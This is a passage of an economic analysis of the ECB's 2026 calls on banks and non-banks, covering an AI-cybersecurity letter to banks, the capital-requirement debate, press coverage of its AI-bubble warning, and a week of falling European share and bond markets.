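The ECB made its main request of 2026 in a letter to the 110 banks it supervises directly. Buch (2026), chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote the letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, on 7 July and gave chief executives until 31 October to submit an action plan. Banks had to explain how they would fix flaws faster, improve their monitoring and check that suppliers were ready. For the longer term, she wanted them to replace outdated systems and practise recovering from large attacks. She also told them to promptly address relevant weaknesses supervisors had already found,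 and to start moving to encryption that can withstand quantum computers.

To free staff for this work, Buch postponed a yearly questionnaire on technology risk from September to February. By 9 November the ECB was assessing the plans and looking for good practices to share with other banks.

ActuIA's *AI & Banks* objected that the ECB can demand tests and deadlines but cannot give banks the AI models that find the flaws. DORA doesn't guarantee access to them either. Even with a good plan, a bank without these models may have to defend itself with weaker tools than its attackers use.

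### Should banks get simpler or lower requirements?

Banks have a good case that the capital rules are too complicated. A large euro area bank must meet a legal minimum, the ECB's own requirement and guidance, and up to four kinds of buffer. A separate limit is based on the bank's total exposures, regardless of their risk. Even professional investors can struggle to work out how much of a bank's capital is free.

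Many banks also want lower requirements, and point to the United States, where regulators eased a leverage rule for the largest banks in late 2025. American investment banks compete with Deutsche Bank and BNP Paribas for clients. The EU has accepted this argument in one area, postponing new capital rules for banks' trading from 2025 to 2027, largely because the United States had not adopted its own version.

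Shareholders would gain from a general cut in capital requirements. Suppose a bank has €16 of capital for every €100 of risk-weighted assets and earns 10% on it, or €1.60 a year. If it replaces €2 of capital with debt that costs 3%, its profit falls to €1.54, but the return on the remaining €14 rises to 11%. Borrowers would gain much less, because if investors expect 10% on capital, the change makes €100 of loans only 14 cents a year cheaper to fund.

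The ECB maintains that banks have enough capital to lend. It attributes recent lending to companies mainly to weak demand and banks' caution about risk, and its survey of banks shows no sign of limits on supply. Banks have no obvious reason to hide a shortage of capital in that survey. But caution is hard to separate from concern about capital, since a bank that rejects a start-up as too risky may also be thinking of the capital the loan would tie up. In May, companies reported that loans had become harder to get.

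The ECB supports simpler rules. In December 2025 its task force on simplification proposed merging the capital buffers into two, one that authorities can release and one that they can't, without making banks less resilient. Everyone would then know how much capital an authority could free in a crisis. The change would need a new EU law.

The ECB also wants to make it easier for banks to operate across borders, which would probably help them compete with American banks more than lower capital requirements would. An American bank can serve a huge market under largely common rules and sell many of its mortgages to government-backed companies. A European bank faces different insolvency laws, taxes and deposit insurance in each country, and national authorities may want it to keep capital and cash within their borders.

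The banks' argument is therefore strongest for trading, where American rivals can directly undercut them, and much weaker for ordinary lending. The ECB's plan also has a political weakness, because once lawmakers reopen the rules to merge the buffers, banks will press them to make the two new buffers smaller than the old ones combined.

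## How the press, the industry and markets responded

On Monday 16 November, headlines about the ECB's calls were mostly about the changes Vujčić wanted. After the Review came out on Wednesday, they were about the dangers, especially AI's resemblance to earlier bubbles. European shares fell every day that week, though the timing suggests that the ECB had little to do with it.

### From "overhauls" to bubbles

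On Monday, Morningstar carried a Dow Jones report that used the word "overhauls" in its headline and described the ECB's requests for investment funds, money market funds and hedge funds. Jakubowski, writing for the derivatives trade press, led with leverage limits for hedge funds. EconoTimes also mentioned the safeguards in its Monday headline.

By Wednesday the ECB's comparison of AI borrowing with the dotcom and subprime bubbles had taken over. Lichtenberg kept close to the ECB's wording in Fortune, but other journalists changed it. Euronews compared the AI boom as a whole with the dotcom bubble and left subprime lending out of the headline. Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026) went further than the ECB and called AI a bubble. (The FOMC is the Fed committee that sets American interest rates.)

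The changes affect the meaning, because a comparison with the dotcom years suggests the main worry is overpriced shares, while the ECB's comparison was about borrowing. Still, the Euronews headline fits euro area investors fairly well, since they own far more AI shares than AI debt.

The ECB's requests were harder to find in Wednesday's coverage. Xinhua reported the risks from AI, government debt and geopolitics, and the weaknesses among non-banks, but none of the reforms the ECB wanted. EconoTimes also led with the risks, although it noted that the safeguards for non-banks were less developed.

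The ECB's presentation probably explains much of this. Vujčić said on Monday that his "key message" was the need for more market-based finance, and then tied it to stronger safeguards. The title of the Review's press release listed three risks and no reforms. In the Review itself, the box on AI debt is on page 49 and the section on rules for non-banks starts on page 94. A reporter short of time would reach the AI box first, and it contained a new figure of more than $4 trillion, while the requests for non-banks were mostly a year old.

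Coverage in other languages was similar. Euronews ran its story in German, French, Italian and Spanish with the same dotcom comparison in the headline. Bentzien (2026) led *EZB/Vujcic*, a story for Dow Jones's German service, with Vujčić's statement that risks to financial stability were elevated. Bentzien also wrote separate stories that day on French bond spreads and on whether non-banks might get access to the ECB's balance sheet, so the service covered policy more than this headline suggests. By Thursday morning, the topic of the day in the service's *MORNING BRIEFING* (2026) was Anthropic's stock market listing.

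### Reactions to the calls

On the left, Nick Beams argued in the World Socialist Web Site's *ECB says financial system recalls subprime bubble that sparked 2008 crisis* (2026) that the possible triggers of a crisis all come from how the AI boom works. Data-centre developers and providers of computing power borrow enormous sums against profits they have yet to earn. The argument has some force, because the ECB addressed its requests to funds, banks and governments, and none of those requests would stop a chipmaker from financing its own customers. But the headline extends the ECB's comparison from AI debt to the entire financial system, and the ECB had judged the banks able to absorb shocks.

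Some market professionals were more hopeful than the ECB, although they were commenting on share prices rather than its proposals. On the day of the Review, Robert Greil, chief strategist at the private bank Merck Finck, thought Nvidia's strong results and the coming Anthropic listing could improve the mood around technology shares. He also said that doubts about the profitability of AI investment, technology valuations and the durability of growth had recently increased a lot, according to trend.at's *Euro-Stoxx-50 fällt um 0,9 Prozent* (2026). Investors therefore already shared many of the ECB's worries before the Review.

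EFAMA and AIMA, the fund and hedge fund trade bodies, had raised their main objections before the speech. Vujčić's requests gave them little reason to change their minds, since most of the ideas were familiar.

In the following weeks, the Commission judged draft budgets, the Bank of England reported on hedge funds and Parliament's economic committee voted on EU supervision. The work behind all three began well before Vujčić spoke, so although they somewhat resemble replies, they are little evidence of the ECB's influence.

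### Five days of falling shares

The Euro Stoxx 50 is an index of 50 large euro area companies. The Austrian news agency APA reported the index's closing level each day on the business site trend.at, along with the likely reasons for the change.

| Day in November | Euro Stoxx 50 | European technology shares | Reasons that APA or its analysts gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 16 (the speech) | −0.60% | Weakest sector | Falls on Wall Street, interest rates, Nvidia, the coming Anthropic listing |
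| Tuesday 17 | −2.15% | −3.9% | Weak American markets, nerves before Nvidia's results |
| Wednesday 18 (the Review) | −0.93% | Fairly stable | Euro area inflation of 4%, only brief relief over Nvidia |
| Thursday 19 | −0.66% | Almost unchanged | Investors waiting for Anthropic's first share price |
| Friday 20 | −2.81% | Almost −7% | Anthropic's fading gains, Nvidia, interest rates, the strong dollar |

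Together, the five falls took about 7% off the index. By Friday evening the index was at its lowest since May, according to trend.at's *Europas Börsen tiefrot* (2026), and technology shares had lost more than 16% since their peak in early October.

Shares in ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, fell about 12% over the week, despite gains on Wednesday and Thursday. Britain's FTSE 100, which contains few technology companies, also fell, by about 5%, so the decline was too broad for AI to be the whole explanation.

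Banks had problems of their own. Trend.at's *Euro-Stoxx-50 fällt um 0,6 Prozent* (2026) reported that UniCredit fell 0.4% and Commerzbank 0.6% on Monday, even though the Commission had found no competition problem with UniCredit's planned takeover of Commerzbank. On Tuesday banks were among the big losers. Deutsche Bank dropped 6.0% after several media outlets alleged that it had neglected its money-laundering controls for years, according to trend.at's *Europas Leitbörsen verlieren vor Nvidia-Zahlen* (2026). The bank replied that the events were many years old and that it had changed fundamentally since 2018.

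Worries about AI also spread to other companies that week. Copper prices fell on Wednesday because traders feared that data-centre construction would slow, and shares in the mining companies Glencore, Anglo American and Antofagasta fell by between 6.1% and 7.9%. On Friday Siemens Energy and Schneider Electric, which supply equipment for power grids and data centres, fell sharply, while the drug maker Sanofi and the food company Danone rose. This fits the ECB's view that a change of mood about AI would affect other shares, though on Friday investors still distinguished between companies that depend on the AI build-out and those that do not.

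### Anthropic's first two days

Before the listing, Andreas Lipkow, an analyst at the broker CMC Markets, said in trend.at's *Europas Börsen im Minus* (2026) that a success could strengthen confidence in the vast spending on AI infrastructure. If the shares came under pressure, he said, investors would look more critically at large technology companies' valuations and how they were investing.

Anthropic had sold the shares at $83. They began trading at $111.50 on Thursday, just after European exchanges had closed, rose as high as $115 and ended the day at about $97. That was 17% above the offering price but 13% below the first market price. Early on Friday, the shares fell back close to $83.

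European investors could not react to all of this until Friday, which was the worst day of the week for technology shares. That fits Lipkow's warning, but other news pushed prices in the same direction. The listing may already have affected prices on Thursday, if some investors sold other shares to buy Anthropic's.

### Government bonds and the euro

Government bonds moved much less. The Italian ten-year yield was 4.43% on Monday morning, according to QuiFinanza's *Spread a 105 punti, perché non si abbassa* (2026), and 4.42% on Thursday, the morning after the Review, according to QuiFinanza's *Spread a 105 punti, i rendimenti del Btp italiani* (2026). On Friday it was 4.40%. The French yield slipped only from 4.88% on Tuesday to 4.87% on Friday. These quotes come from different times of day, so a difference of one or two hundredths of a point is not meaningful.

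The ten-year German yield fell more clearly, from about 3.38% on Monday to 3.30% on Friday, which raised the bond's price by about 0.7%. This often happens when shares fall. Unlike in March 2020, investors do not seem to have sold safe government bonds to raise cash, so the week's losses did not turn into the kind of bond market trouble the ECB fears.

Because the Italian yield fell less than the German one, the spread between them widened from 105 basis points on Monday morning to about 110 on Friday. It had narrowed to 108 by the next Monday, according to Zazoom's *Spread a 108 punti base ma i rendimenti tornano a calare* (2026). If investors had taken the ECB's statement that fiscal consolidation was overdue as new information about Italy, the spread should have jumped on Wednesday or Thursday, but it was 104 on Wednesday morning, according to QuiFinanza's *Spread di nuovo in calo, obiettivo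 scendere sotto i 100 punti* (2026), and 105 a day later.

The dollar was strong against the euro at the end of the week. Currency analysts at Commerzbank pointed out that investors expected three interest rate rises in the United States by the end of 2027 but only two in the euro area. Higher American rates make dollars more attractive to hold, which tends to weaken the euro.

### Why the ECB probably didn't cause the fall

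Any effect the ECB had on share prices should have been clearest soon after each publication. On Monday the Euro Stoxx 50 was down 0.04% about an hour into trading, according to trend.at's *Europas Leitbörsen am Vormittag wenig bewegt* (2026). The Dow Jones report on the speech appeared at 10:21, and at midday APA still described European markets as hardly changed. The larger loss came later, alongside falls on Wall Street. Technology shares in Japan and South Korea had already dropped before European trading began.

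The Review was out by 11:08 on Wednesday, when EconoTimes reported on it. The index was up 0.28% at midday, according to trend.at's *Stabilität in Europa* (2026). It then lost about 1.2% by the close. *Europa Schluss* (2026) reported that it began to fall as trading started in the United States.

The market moves fit the news about Nvidia and inflation better than the ECB's warning, although American investors may have read about the Review when their working day began. A warning about AI should hurt technology shares most, but these held up fairly well on Wednesday, with ASML up 1.9%, and technology was the best-performing sector on Thursday.

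None of APA's five closing reports mentioned the ECB's warning, and they gave plenty of other reasons for the fall. This is only weak evidence that the warning didn't contribute, because reporters' explanations for market moves are often guesses.

The ECB's calls competed with other news. Nvidia was in a leadership crisis after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned, and it published its results on Tuesday evening. The Fed's own stability report, which also warned about AI, was still in the news, and Fortune covered it on the 17th. Midweek, the minutes of the Fed's latest meeting showed that governor Christopher Waller had pushed for a half-point rise in interest rates. Investors were worried about higher rates and already considered a quarter-point rise in December almost certain.

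Vujčić had set out the ECB's main points in a speech two days before the Review appeared, so investors who followed the ECB already knew the conclusion. The Review added figures and detail.

The Review may still have had a small effect on share prices. Benjamin Born, Michael Ehrmann and Marcel Fratzscher studied more than 1,000 stability reports, speeches and interviews from 37 central banks. They found in 2014 that the reports tended to move share prices in the direction of their tone, while speeches had only modest effects in calm times. Some fund managers may have read the Review and reduced their AI holdings over the following weeks.

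The Euro Stoxx 50 moved by an average of 1.4% a day, so one week of prices is too little to detect an effect of, say, 0.2% from the ECB's calls. A fall in share prices would also be a poor measure of success, since most of the ECB's requests need action from lawmakers, supervisors and governments.
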